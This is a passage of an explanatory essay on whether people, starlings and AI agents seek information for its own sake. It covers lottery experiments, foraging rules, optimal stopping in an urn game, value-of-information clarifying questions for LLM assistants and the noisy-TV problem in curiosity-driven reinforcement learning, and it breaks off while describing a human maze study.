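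Researchers have separated savouring from the wish to reduce uncertainty by having 257 people play two lotteries at once. In each round, a computer drew one prize from each lottery, and the player's score was the sum. Players could look at either prize for free, but not both, and looking did not change what they won. The lotteries varied in their average prize and in how widely the prizes were spread. Suppose one prize could be anything from 100 to 180 points and the other from 300 to 320. A player who wants to savour a big prize should look at the second, but one who wants to know her total as exactly as possible should look at the first, because that leaves a range of only 20 points instead of 80.

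Almost half of the players (49%) favoured both lotteries with a wider spread and lotteries with a higher average, while 17% responded only to the spread and 18% only to the average. When 140 of the players also played for losses instead of gains, they tended to look at the smaller loss, so they were not simply drawn to the largest number on the screen.

These results are hard to explain if people only want to reduce their uncertainty about how much they will win. Anticipation matters too. But a player's choice of the wider lottery doesn't show whether she dislikes uncertainty or likes knowledge. The wider lottery in the example has four times as many possible prizes, so learning its outcome gives her two more bits of information, and either motive would lead her to pick it.

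People may also choose the informative option because they misjudge what it pays. If hearing good news early is pleasant, they might remember the option as paying more than it did. *The effect of noninstrumental information on reward learning* (Embrey, Li and colleagues, 2024) investigated this with a game in which participants chose between "Find Out Now" and "Keep It Secret" 60 times. Both options won half the time, after a 20-second wait. Players who chose "Find Out Now" immediately saw a happy or sad face that told them whether they had won. But their wins averaged 80 points, against 120 for "Keep It Secret", so each early answer cost them 20 points on average, or 2 cents. Players had to learn this by playing.

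For comparison, other participants chose between a square and a triangle with the same two payoffs and no early news. In the first experiment, with 99 people, the odds of choosing the poorer option were 1.76 times as high when it came with early news. In the second, with 253 people, they were 1.46 times as high. People chose the poorer option less often as they gained experience, whether or not it came with early news.

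The researchers also asked participants to estimate how many points each option gave. In the first experiment, early news had no clear effect on these estimates. In the second, some measures suggested that people overrated the poorer option when it was informative, but Embrey and colleagues found no consistent bias. The estimates were noisy, and the researchers had to discard many implausible ones, so a small distortion remains possible. Overall, though, people seem to have chosen early news because they wanted it, not because they misjudged the points.

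Feelings explain why people want early news much better than later use does. They are a weaker explanation for the balloon game described earlier, in which people asked how many points they could have won and on average felt worse for knowing. Those people may have misjudged how they would feel. But if they knew the answer would probably make them feel worse and asked anyway, they wanted something other than a better mood.

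### A foraging rule in the wrong place

Starlings will give up far more than 2 cents' worth for early news. In experiments by Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, wild-caught starlings pecked one of two keys and got food or nothing ten seconds later. One key paid off 20% of the time, and its colour changed at once to show whether food was coming. The other paid off 50% of the time, but the bird could not tell what it would get until the ten seconds were up. The six birds in the analysis chose the informative key 99.9% of the time. The researchers then made that key worse and worse:

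| Chance of food from the informative key | Food lost by always choosing it | Information gain, in bits | How often the birds chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 0.72 | 99.9% |
| 15% | 70% | 0.61 | Almost always |
| 10% | 80% | 0.47 | Almost always |
| 5% | 90% | 0.29 | About 75% |
| 0% | 100% | 0 | Almost never |

The birds understood the signals. When the researchers let them choose between the colours, they preferred the one that guaranteed food to the ones that meant an even chance of food. They hardly ever picked the one that meant no food.

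Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that the birds follow a rule suited to hunting. In the wild, a bird that sees its prey escape can abandon the chase and look for something else. In the laboratory, a starling that learns no food is coming still has to sit through the ten seconds. The rule does not count this wait as lost time, because in nature the bird would not have waited.

Let p be the chance of catching a prey animal, t the length of a full chase and s the time the bird spends searching for each prey, ignoring the time it takes to eat. If the bird can't tell how a chase will end, it catches p/(s + t) prey per second. If it can see at once that a chase is hopeless and give up, it spends chasing time only on successful chases and catches p/(s + pt).

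Suppose a chase takes ten seconds and a search takes two.

- One kind of prey escapes 80% of the time, but the bird can see immediately that it has got away. In 100 encounters, the bird spends 200 seconds searching and 200 seconds on the 20 successful chases. It catches 3 a minute.
- Another kind escapes only half the time, but the bird has to finish every chase to find out. In 100 encounters, it spends 200 seconds searching and 1,000 seconds chasing. It catches 50 prey, or 2.5 a minute.

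The prey that escapes more often is the better one to hunt. But if the bird had to continue its hopeless chases, as the starlings in effect did, it would catch only one a minute.

With these numbers, this advantage disappears once a search takes longer than about 3.3 seconds, and the second kind of prey becomes the better choice. Vasconcelos and colleagues propose that starlings also ignore search time when they compare two options, because it is the same for both. If s is zero, the bird's estimate for the informative prey is p/pt, or 1/t, however small p is. That would explain why the starlings hardly reacted when the researchers cut the chance of food from 20% to 10%, but not why some of them wavered at 5%.

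In a second experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues delayed the informative signal until the end of the ten seconds. The birds could no longer learn early that no food was coming and ignore the rest of the wait. As the researchers had predicted, the birds switched almost completely to the key that gave more food. But birds that disliked suspense would also have switched, because neither key now shortened the suspense.

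A fondness for information could explain the starlings' choices only if it were very strong. At 10%, a bird gives up an average of 0.4 of a food reward per choice for 0.47 bits. It would have to value a bit at about 0.85 of a reward or more, just to learn something ten seconds early. That is a lot of food for a hungry bird to give up, and the foraging rule explains the same choices without assuming any fondness for information.

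Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2024) review experiments on several species in *To know or not to know*. They point out that rats stop choosing the informative option when it means giving up a lot of food, which the original foraging model could not explain. They also discuss a simpler idea, that animals come to like any signal that often precedes food. This fits some findings, such as pigeons' apparent lack of interest in signals that bring only bad news. But when Vasconcelos and colleagues removed the signal for food and left only the one for no food, starlings still came to choose the informative key about 98% of the time. Goldfish also learn to associate signals with food, yet they showed no preference for early news even after they had learned how the task worked. More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and Ajuwon and colleagues think this may be the case for rats and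 monkeys.

Even if the foraging explanation is right about why starlings have this preference, the preference may still be a built-in drive, like curiosity in children. Natural selection may have given starlings a liking for signals that show whether food is coming, because such signals were usually useful. A starling with that liking would now want the information for its own sake.

Selection could also have produced the same choices without giving the birds any desire for information. A starling might want only food but consistently underestimate how long it takes to get, because it doesn't count the time it spends waiting when it can tell no food is coming. This is closer to the mechanism that Vasconcelos and colleagues describe, and Ajuwon and colleagues conclude that, if such an account is right, the preference need not reflect curiosity.

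Ajuwon and colleagues suggest testing which animals are curious by offering them facts unrelated to food, such as information about other animals or the layout of their habitat. A starling that merely miscounts its waiting time would have no reason to give up food for such facts.

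## When the search for information stops

In most of the experiments described so far, people and animals chose whether to learn a single fact. Real inquiry usually happens in small steps, and the inquirer has to decide when she has learned enough. A detective, for example, can nearly always interview one more witness. A detective who only wants to solve the case and one who loves knowledge will both stop at some point, and the one who loves knowledge may even stop first, though we might expect her to carry on.

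### The rule for stopping

Suppose an urn of red and blue balls is equally likely to be 70% red or 30% red. A player can draw one ball at a time, putting each one back, and every draw costs 0.3. She can stop whenever she likes and guess which kind of urn it is. She wins 10 if she is right and nothing if she is wrong.

She only needs to track the lead, which is how many more balls of one colour than the other she has drawn. Each red ball multiplies the odds that the urn is mostly red by 7/3, and each blue ball divides them by 7/3. So a lead of one makes her 70% sure that the urn holds mostly the leading colour, a lead of two 84.5% and a lead of three 92.7%.

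A purely instrumental agent should stop when the expected benefit of continuing, including the benefit of any later draws, no longer exceeds the expected cost. In symbols:

W(b) = max{ S(b), E[W(b′)] − c }

Here b is what the agent believes now, S(b) is the expected payoff of her best guess given those beliefs, c is the cost of a draw, and b′ is what she will believe after the next draw. W(b) is the value of her position when she can either stop or draw again. W appears on both sides because she will face the same choice after the next draw.

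In the urn game, the best policy is to stop at some fixed lead, so we can find it by comparing the possible leads. A player who stops at a lead of two guesses right 84.5% of the time, which is worth 8.45. Each draw moves the lead towards the true colour by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. When she stops, the true colour is two ahead 84.5% of the time and two behind 15.5% of the time, or 1.38 ahead on average. Reaching that point takes an average of 1.38 / 0.4 = 3.4 draws, which cost 1.03 and leave her with 7.41. Waiting for a lead of three would leave her with 7.35, because the extra draws cost slightly more than the extra accuracy is worth, so she should stop at two.

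### Why looking one draw ahead misleads

A player who asks only whether the next ball is worth its price can stop too soon. Suppose the first ball is red, so that guessing "mostly red" is now worth 7. If the second ball is also red, she will make the same guess with more confidence. If it is blue, she is back to even odds, and "mostly red" is still as good a guess as any. The second ball therefore can't improve her guess, and its value under the value-of-information formula is 0.58 × 8.45 + 0.42 × 5 − 7 = 0. An agent that looked only one draw ahead would stop after the first ball, 70% sure, even if a correct guess paid a million.

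The second ball is worth buying because the player can draw a third if the second is blue. Suppose she plans to stop if the second ball is red and to draw just once more if it is blue. If it is blue, the third ball will put one colour ahead again, so her guess will be worth 7, less the 0.3 she pays for that ball. The plan is worth 0.58 × 8.45 + 0.42 × 6.7 − 0.3 = 7.41, compared with 7 for stopping after the first ball.

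This can mislead anyone who uses decision-irrelevant facts to test for terminal curiosity. The second ball is decision-irrelevant when taken by itself, so an onlooker who valued it that way would conclude that a player who paid for it wanted knowledge for its own sake, when she was only trying to win 10.

### Stopping for the love of knowledge

Now suppose that a correct guess pays nothing, but the player values knowledge at 5 per bit, like the second geologist. The first ball gives her 0.12 bits on average, worth 0.59, so she buys it. She learns less from later balls because she is already fairly sure. The next ball is worth 0.50 to her at a lead of one, 0.32 at a lead of two, and 0.16 at a lead of three. That last value is less than the price, so she stops at a lead of three.

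The table shows what each kind of player expects to be left with if she stops at a given lead. The best figure in each column is in bold.

| Lead at which she stops | Average number of draws | Wants only a prize of 10 | Wants only a prize of 20 | Wants only knowledge | Wants knowledge and a prize of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 6.70 | 13.70 | 0.29 | 7.29 |
| 2 | 3.4 | **7.41** | 15.86 | 0.85 | 9.30 |
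| 3 | 6.4 | 7.35 | **16.62** | **1.19** | 10.46 |
| 4 | 9.3 | 6.87 | 16.54 | 1.16 | **10.83** |
| 5 | 12.1 | 6.21 | 16.07 | 0.82 | 10.68 |

The player who wants only a prize of 20 and the player who wants only knowledge both stop at three, so someone watching them draw could not tell them apart. The end of a search is therefore very weak evidence that the player wanted the information only as a means. A player who is curious for its own sake also has a reason to stop, because each additional bit of information takes more draws as the answer becomes clearer.

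The players do differ in how their stopping points move when the prize changes:

| What the player wants | Lead at which she stops, with no prize | With a prize of 10 | With a prize of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prize only | She draws nothing | 2 | 3 |
| Knowledge only | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both | 3 | 4 | 5 |

A player who wants only the prize searches more as the stake rises and doesn't search at all when the stake is zero. A player who wants only knowledge searches the same amount whatever the stake. A player with both motives searches more as the stake rises, but still searches when the stake is zero.

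An experiment that removes the prize can still fail to detect a weaker curiosity. The first ball would be worth only 0.24 to a player who valued knowledge at 2 per bit, so with no prize she would not pay 0.3 to draw it. But with a prize of 10, her curiosity would lead her to stop at a lead of three instead of two. To detect curiosity like hers, an experimenter should make the draws cheaper as well as remove the prize.

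### People who stop too soon

To use the stopping point as evidence, we need to know how close people come to the best policy when they have something to gain. Coffman, Kostyshak and Saygin (2025), in *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions*, ran an experiment much like the urn game. About 1,600 people recruited online judged whether job candidates had scored in the top half on a short maths and science test. They knew that the candidate came from a group in which either 60% or 40% had done so. Before deciding, they could buy up to five signals, one at a time, for 5 cents each. Each signal was right 75% of the time. A correct judgment paid 7 dollars and a wrong one paid 50 cents.

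The researchers compared these evaluators with an ideal Bayesian, an imaginary agent that updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule and buys a signal whenever doing so raises its expected earnings. Those expected earnings include the value of being able to buy more signals later. The Bayesian always bought at least three signals. The evaluators bought 2.3 on average, with fewer than three in 54% of cases and none in a quarter of cases.

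Some of these early stops were nearly harmless. Suppose a candidate comes from the stronger group and the first two signals are good. Under the Bayesian model, the verdict is now 93% certain, and only three bad signals in a row would change it. Buying a third signal is still the better choice, because the chance of catching a mistake that way is worth about 9.5 cents and continuing the search costs about 6.9 cents on average. An evaluator who stopped at two would lose less than 3 cents.

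Buying nothing was a much bigger mistake, because a single signal raised the chance of a correct verdict from 60% to 75%, a gain worth about 97 cents. Coffman and colleagues calculated that, in about half of all cases, evaluators stopped when the next signal was worth more than 50 cents, ten times its price. Another group, who had to look at all five signals, gave wrong verdicts 16% of the time, compared with 25% for those who could choose how many to buy.

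The evaluators weren't saving time by skipping signals, because they had to do a small chore for each one they skipped. But only one participant in ten received a bonus, and it depended on just one of the five candidates that person had judged. Each verdict therefore had a 1 in 50 chance of counting, so a signal worth 97 cents if the verdict counted was worth about 2 cents in advance. The price shrank in the same proportion, but the effort of thinking about the signal did not. Coffman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out mental effort as a reason for stopping.

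None of this shows that the evaluators lacked curiosity. They might have wanted to know how well a candidate did, but not enough to make the effort. In Artemov and Pan's study, participants would on average pay less for useful information than it was worth, although some would pay even for information they could not use.

### People who search too long

Other experiments have found the opposite mistake. Attaallah, Petitet and Husain (2025), in *Active information sampling in health and disease*, review decades of research and conclude that people often gather too much information when each observation has an explicit cost, particularly a high one, and too little when observations cost little or nothing. The healthy adults in *Hyperreactivity to uncertainty is a key feature of subjective cognitive impairment* did both, depending on the cost. Those in *The role of the human hippocampus in decision-making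 under uncertainty* gathered less as the cost rose, but still too much when it was high. However, Lu, Yi and Zhang (2019), in *Autistic traits influence the strategic diversity of information sampling*, found that participants came close to the best policy overall.

Curiosity could explain why someone buys too much information when it is expensive. It can't explain why the same person buys too little when it is cheap, since a curious person should then buy more than the instrumental rule implies. Effort or impatience could explain only why they buy too little. People seem instead to adjust to the price in the right direction, but not far enough.

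They seem to make a similar mistake about the quality of evidence. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021), participants guessed which of two decks the computer had drawn from, and could buy up to three cards as evidence. A card was worth its price only if it made a correct guess at least 57% likely. Yet most participants bought at least one card when it made a correct guess only 55% or even 52.5% likely. When a card was right 73% of the time, buying three was best, but 81% of participants bought fewer.

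The paper's main explanation is that people misjudge how informative evidence is. In a separate part of the experiment, participants drew conclusions that were too strong from weak evidence and too weak from strong evidence. Someone who overestimates a nearly worthless card will pay too much for it, even without being curious about it. However, the average mistake doesn't look large enough to fully explain the overpaying. On the curve fitted to participants' judgements, a typical person treats a 55% card as if it were about a 56.5% card, which is still not worth buying. Some participants exaggerated far more than others, and the paper allows that some may have been curious about the draw itself. But curiosity does not explain why so many people bought too few of the good cards.

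### How miscalculation imitates or hides curiosity

Attaallah and colleagues describe an early finding that people who searched too long gave new evidence too little weight. The urn game shows why this error looks like curiosity. Suppose the player wants only the prize of 10, and rightly stops once she feels 84.5% sure. If each ball shifts her log odds only half as much as it should, she will need a lead of four to feel that sure, which is where the player who wants both knowledge and the prize stops.

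The opposite mistake, giving the evidence too much weight, hides curiosity. The player with both motives should stop when she is 96.7% sure, at a lead of four. If she gives each ball twice the weight it deserves, she will feel that sure at a lead of two and stop where a player who wants only the prize would. An onlooker can't tell from the stopping point alone whether a player has an unusual motive or has misjudged the evidence.

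The experimenter's calculation may also leave out some reasons to stop searching. Attaallah and colleagues mention boredom, fatigue and the effort of keeping track of evidence, any of which could hide curiosity by making people stop early. Time spent on one question also can't be spent earning on the next, so someone who stops "too soon" may be maximising what she earns per minute. *Boosting Serotonin Increases Information Gathering by Reducing Subjective Cognitive Costs* used a game in which players could turn over up to 25 cards, in one version for free, before guessing the majority colour. If a drug can lead people to turn over more cards by making it feel like less work, as the title reports, then the number of cards they turn over is not a pure measure of how much they want to know.

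An experimenter can try to estimate how burdensome people find searching. For example, *Interpretable abstractions of artificial neural networks predict behavior and neural activity* compared human searches with an optimal policy computed by dynamic programming, which breaks a long series of choices into single steps. That policy depended on assumptions about this burden. Ordinary searchers will look curious if the assumed burden is too high, and curious ones will look lazy if it is too low.

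Seeing how people's behavior changes with practice helps to distinguish mistakes from motives. Artemov and Pan's participants played 15 practice rounds before the main experiment. At first they bought too much information, but this tendency faded, and in some later rounds they bought too little. This pattern is more likely if they were learning how the game worked than if they were buying information because they liked having it, although people can also get bored of a question.

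Removing the prize helps more. The player who underweights evidence stops at a lead of four when the prize is 10, but when the prize is zero she has no reason to draw, however badly she misjudges the evidence, because a correct guess pays nothing. She does have to understand this, and some of Artemov and Pan's participants may not have.

Taking the prize away is a better test than changing its size, because people respond too little to the price and quality of information and may also respond too little to the size of the prize. Someone who wanted only the prize might then search hardly any longer for 20 than for 10, and an observer could wrongly conclude that she wanted only knowledge.

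### A machine that asks only when it is worth the trouble

Programmers can write the instrumental rule into a machine. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI assistants built on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. A user who asks an assistant to book a flight to London may not mention her budget or whether she minds changing planes. The assistant can guess, or it can ask and risk annoying her.

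Under the method, the assistant goes through these steps before each question:

1. The language model lists a few questions with a fixed set of possible answers, and puts a probability on each thing the user might want.
2. For each question, it predicts how likely each answer is, and works out how its probabilities would change in response.
3. The program uses these figures to calculate the value of information for each question.
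4. It subtracts a fixed cost for the user's time and trouble. If the best question is still worth more than zero, it asks that question and starts again. Otherwise it acts.

The researchers compared this method with a common alternative, in which an assistant keeps asking questions until its confidence passes a threshold, such as 90%. In one example, they set a penalty of 0.05 for each question and made a correct answer worth 1 for identifying an animal and 10 for diagnosing a patient. The new method stopped after 8 questions about the animal, while the threshold method took 17 to reach the same correct answer. For the patient, the threshold method stopped after 9 questions with the wrong diagnosis, while the new method continued to 13 and changed its answer.

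That is how an instrumental inquirer should respond to stakes, but the two games also differed in other ways, such as having 100 possible animals and only 15 possible diseases. Changing the cost within each game gives a cleaner comparison. When the researchers raised it from 0.01 to 0.05, the version built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cut its questions about animals from 8.5 to 4.2 on average, but its questions about patients only from 7.6 to 7.0. The version built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 barely changed its number of questions in either game.

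The method looks only one question ahead, so it can stop too early, like the player who stops after one ball. It can also ask too many questions. When each question carried a penalty of 0.20, the assistant scored −0.96 on average, worse than the zero that Dong and colleagues report for asking nothing. Someone who saw only the number of questions might have called the assistant curious, but the method's formula does not reward knowledge. The assistant asked questions whose answers were worth less than the penalty, probably because of errors in the language model's estimates. An assistant that picks whichever question looks most valuable will tend to pick questions whose value it has overestimated.

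If a correct answer had no value, however, the assistant would ask no questions. The program would multiply the language model's probabilities by zero, subtract the penalty for asking, and stop, no matter how inaccurate those probabilities were.

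## Interest in unpredictable noise

The more balls a player draws from the urn, the less she has left to learn, but noise such as television static is as unpredictable after an hour of watching as it was at the start. An agent that wanted information only as a means would therefore have no reason to watch it. Some of the curious programs that researchers have built will watch static indefinitely. Noise is still a limited test for terminal curiosity, because only some kinds of curiosity make static attractive.

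### Surprise, novelty and information gain

An outcome is surprising if the agent thought it unlikely. The usual measure of surprise is −log₂ p, where p is the outcome's probability. Heads on a fair coin carries 1 bit of surprise, and a one-in-a-thousand event carries about 10. Entropy is the average surprise over all possible outcomes.

An outcome is novel if the agent has rarely encountered it, whether or not the agent expected it this time. *Novelty is not surprise* (Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference between novelty and surprise with a fridge. If you know that your room-mate has sent the fridge away for repair, the kitchen without it is novel but not surprising. If the fridge then comes back a week early, seeing it is surprising but not novel.

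An agent can be surprised without learning anything that lasts. Suppose it keeps tossing a coin that it knows is fair. Every toss gives it 1 bit of surprise, because it can never predict the outcome with better than even odds. But it learns nothing about the coin's bias (the chance of heads on each toss), because it already knows that the bias is one half.

Now suppose the agent has a second coin and thinks that every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The first toss again carries 1 bit of surprise, but this time it is also evidence. If the coin lands heads, a bias towards heads becomes more likely. The expected information gain about the bias is the surprise the agent expects now, minus the surprise it would expect if it already knew the bias:

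information gain = 1 − ∫₀¹ h(θ) dθ ≈ 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits

Here θ is the bias, and h(θ) is the entropy of one toss of a coin with that bias. The integral averages this over all the possible biases. The 0.72 bits are noise, which would remain even if the agent knew the bias perfectly. The other 0.28 bits come from its ignorance, and they shrink as it learns:

| Toss | Surprise from the fair coin, in bits | Information about its bias | Average surprise from the unknown coin | Information about its bias |
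|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| 2nd | 1 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| 10th | 1 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.06 |
| 100th | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.007 |

The second geologist values knowledge at 5 per bit. If she wanted to know the bias of the unknown coin, she would pay up to 1.39 for the first toss, 0.30 for the tenth and less than 0.04 for the hundredth. She would pay nothing to see the fair coin tossed. An agent that valued surprise at 5 per bit would keep paying 5 for every toss of the fair coin indefinitely.

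An agent that liked novelty would soon be bored by either coin, because it would have seen both sides. But almost every screen of static would be new to it, since even 100 black or white dots can form about 10³⁰ different pictures.

### Why a curious program gets stuck

Programmers often make software explore by rewarding it for surprise. The program predicts what it will see next, and its intrinsic reward is its prediction error. Predictions tend to be worst in unfamiliar places, so the program gets more reward for going there. This causes trouble if one of those places has a television showing static. Suppose each dot on the screen is randomly black (0) or white (1).

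1. At first the program predicts everything badly, so both the corridors and the screen are rewarding.
2. As it explores, it learns what the corridors look like. Its errors there fall towards zero, and so does its reward.
3. It cannot learn to predict the static. Its best guess for every dot is 0.5, halfway between black and white, which leaves an average squared error of 0.25 however long it watches.
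4. The screen is now more rewarding than anywhere else the program knows. Unexplored rooms might be better still for a while, but to reach them it would have to cross familiar corridors that pay almost nothing.
5. The program learns by trial and error to repeat whatever has paid well, so it goes to the screen and stays there.

Researchers call this the *noisy-TV problem*. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) traces it to 1991, when the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed using prediction errors as rewards. The problem soon became apparent, and in another paper that year he suggested trying to fix it by rewarding the program when its errors fell instead of when they were large.

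Rewarding prediction errors themselves became popular again in 2017, when Pathak and colleagues found a way to filter out some of the noise. Their program predicted only the features of a scene that its own actions could affect, so it could ignore static on a distant screen, which its actions did not change.

The filter did not block noise that a program's own actions could affect. In 2018, Burda et al. trained programs on 54 standard games and tasks with no reward except curiosity, in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. The programs did surprisingly well, because seeking surprise also raises the score in many games. But according to Mavor-Parker and colleagues, the same researchers gave a program a remote control for a noisy television. The program could now change the picture, so the filter let the noise back in.

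### Teaching programs to ignore the screen

Later methods try to reward the program for finding things it can't yet predict but could learn to, and not for finding randomness. Random network distillation, for example, uses a second neural network whose settings are random and never change. The program tries to predict that network's output for whatever it is currently looking at. The same picture always produces the same output, so the program can learn to predict it. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* reports runs that found 20 to 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where players must explore a long way between rewards. A screen that keeps showing unfamiliar pictures can still distract such a program.

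Another approach trains several predictors at once and rewards the program where their predictions differ, as they do for an unexplored room. After enough training on static, they should all produce the same grey image, and the reward disappears.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues proposed a third approach. Their program predicts what it will see and how large an error to expect from chance, then subtracts the expected error from the actual one. They tested it in simple mazes of four and six rooms. In mazes without a television, it explored about as well as a program that sought raw prediction error. When the programs could switch on a television, only theirs explored much of the maze.

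Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, return to something close to Schmidhuber's remedy. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, rewards *learning progress*, the rate at which a program's predictions improve. One network predicts what the program will see next. A second network predicts how large the first one's error would have been before its latest round of training. The reward is

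reward = log(expected error before training) − log(error now)

If the error in a corridor falls from 0.10 to 0.04, the reward is about 0.92 (using natural logarithms). If the error on the static stays at 0.25, the reward is zero. Hou and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, that the reward is zero if and only if the information gain is zero.

In the simplest test, the program saw pairs of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by the same 0, while a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. An ideal curious program would soon lose interest in both. The reward from the new method fell to zero for both kinds of pair after about 150 steps, while Mavor-Parker and colleagues' method took about 400 and favoured the random pairs in the meantime. A third method, which rewards a program for seeing things unlike those it remembers, preferred the random pairs throughout.

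A harder test used a simulated car in a valley. The researchers divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many each program visited. In the noisy version, the program could also choose an action that froze the car and showed the program random numbers.

| Method | What it rewards | Cells visited without noise | Cells visited with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | Falling prediction error | 76.5% | 67.0% |
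| Several predictors | Disagreement between them | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Similarity to memories | Seeing things unlike those remembered | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Random network distillation | Error in predicting a fixed network | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Subtracting expected noise | Error beyond what chance explains | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Pathak's filter | Error about what the program can affect | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Adding noise reduced the new method's exploration the least, but three other methods in the table explored more without noise. The new method's lead with noise is also uncertain, because its results varied widely across five runs. In a three-dimensional maze, it visited the most places in both noisy versions but slightly fewer than the memory-based method in the version without noise. On three Atari games, each tested with and without noise, it scored highest in four of the six cases.

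All of these programs receive a reward for something other than success at a task, but the better ones ignore the static because their designers have found ways to stop rewarding them for watching it.

### An agent that wants nothing but knowledge

Most curious programs are ultimately meant to do something useful. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) describes an agent with no task, whose only goal is to explore its world completely. This agent is a mathematical ideal that no one could run in full. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter) sets out three versions of it.

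In each version, the agent has a list of hypotheses about how its world works. Each hypothesis ν has a weight w(ν), the probability that it is true, which the agent updates by Bayes' rule after every observation. The agent averages the hypotheses' predictions, using these weights, to get the probability ξ(e) of seeing observation e next. In the two early versions, the agent values an observation at either −log ξ(e), its surprise, or −ξ(e). Under both formulas, it most values the observation it considered least likely.

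This works well in a world without chance. If every hypothesis predicts exactly what will happen next, the agent is unsure what it will see only when it is unsure which hypothesis is true. A surprising observation then always rules out at least one hypothesis. If some outcomes are random, an observation can be surprising without ruling out any.

Suppose the agent can either look at a lamp behind a door or roll an eight-sided die that it knows is fair. The lamp is equally likely to be always red or always green. The agent gets 1 bit of surprise from its first look at the lamp and none after that, but it gets 3 bits from every roll of the die. The agent that values surprise will always roll the die and never open the door.

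Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, solved this problem with an agent called KL-KSA. ("KSA" stands for knowledge-seeking agent, and "KL" for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.) The value of an observation to KL-KSA is its information gain about which hypothesis is true:

u(e) = H(w before e) − H(w after e)

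H is the entropy of the agent's weights. The value it expects from an action before taking it is

E[u] = Σ_ν w(ν) · KL(ν ‖ ξ)

where KL(ν ‖ ξ) measures how much hypothesis ν's predictions differ from the agent's overall prediction. Every hypothesis predicts the same thing about the die, so all of these differences are zero and the agent has no reason to roll it. Half of its weight is on a red lamp and half on a green one, so opening the door is worth 1 bit. KL-KSA opens the door.

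Orseau and colleagues proved that KL-KSA does not treat noise as information and that it learns to predict the results of actions it never takes. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) contrasts KL-KSA with the surprise-seeking version, which noise distracts from telling possible worlds apart. The idea of seeking information gain is older than KL-KSA, and *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) also credits it to a 1995 paper by Storck and colleagues.

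Aslanides and colleagues also released software for experimenting with simplified versions of these agents. In one demonstration, each agent moves around a grid of squares, one of which produces random observations and no reward. The two early versions find that square and stay there, leaving much of the grid unexplored. KL-KSA ignores it and explores the rest of the grid as usual.

KL-KSA is designed to seek only knowledge, yet it is as indifferent to known static as an agent that seeks only money. So if an agent walks past the noisy square, we cannot conclude that its curiosity is instrumental, because it may seek only knowledge and recognise that there is none to find there.

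We also can't learn much from a little interest in noise. KL-KSA would toss the coin of unknown bias for a while, and it would watch static for as long as it seriously thought there might be a hidden pattern. An agent that cared only about money might do the same if it thought the pattern could be valuable. We learn more from an agent that keeps watching something it already knows is noise when it could be doing something else.

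Even then, we should check that the noise has no use. A poker player can bluff unpredictably by flipping a coin, and a bank needs random numbers to make secret keys. But if an agent keeps giving something up to watch noise it has no use for, it must be watching for some other reason. It might like surprise or novelty, or it might be collecting a kind of knowledge that KL-KSA leaves out.

### Whether the result of a toss is knowledge

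Someone who watches a fair coin land learns whether it came up heads or tails. Information gain always concerns some question. A toss that gives no information about the coin's bias still gives one bit about how the coin landed.

Some people want to know how random events turned out. A collector of particular facts might record every coin toss, even those that decided nothing, much as some people record the daily weather without hoping to improve the forecast. The volunteers who accepted painful heat to learn what a coin flip had won them showed a similar interest, but they cared about the flip because it had decided their winnings.

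Whether KL-KSA resembles such a collector depends on how we write its list of hypotheses. Suppose it faces a shuffled pack of cards. We could give it a single hypothesis, that the cards come up at random without repeats, and it would learn nothing from turning them over. Or we could give it a separate hypothesis for each possible order of the pack. Every card except the last would then rule out some of those orders, and turning over the whole pack would give the agent about 226 bits of information. Both agents would assign the same probabilities to every card, but only the second would have a reason to turn them over.

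The mathematics doesn't determine which list is right. There is a case for using the second for the cards, because a shuffled pack has a definite order before anyone looks. We can make the same kind of list for future coin tosses, with a separate hypothesis for every possible sequence of results. An agent with that list would toss a fair coin for as long as we let it, and by its own measure it would learn from every toss.

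| What the agent wants | A coin it knows is fair | A coin of unknown bias |
|---|---|---|
| Money, when neither coin has any use | Ignores it | Ignores it |
| To know how each coin behaves | Ignores it | Tosses it for a while |
| Surprise | Keeps tossing | Keeps tossing, unless the coin proves predictable |
| A record of every toss | Keeps tossing | Keeps tossing |

The first two agents behave the same way with the fair coin, although only one of them wants knowledge for its own sake. The coin of unknown bias separates them, but only because its bias is a useless fact that can be learned, and the experiments with lotteries and balloons already used such facts. An agent that keeps tossing the fair coin is not just after money, but we would still need to find out whether it wants the results or just the excitement.

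### People in a maze with a random region

Scientists had long believed that people, unlike simple curious programs, do not get stuck on noise. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, tested this with a maze of 61 pictures. Participants saw one picture at a time with three grey disks below it, and clicking a disk took them to another picture. Three pictures were goals, which participants knew were worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. They had to reach any goal five times, starting again near the beginning each time.

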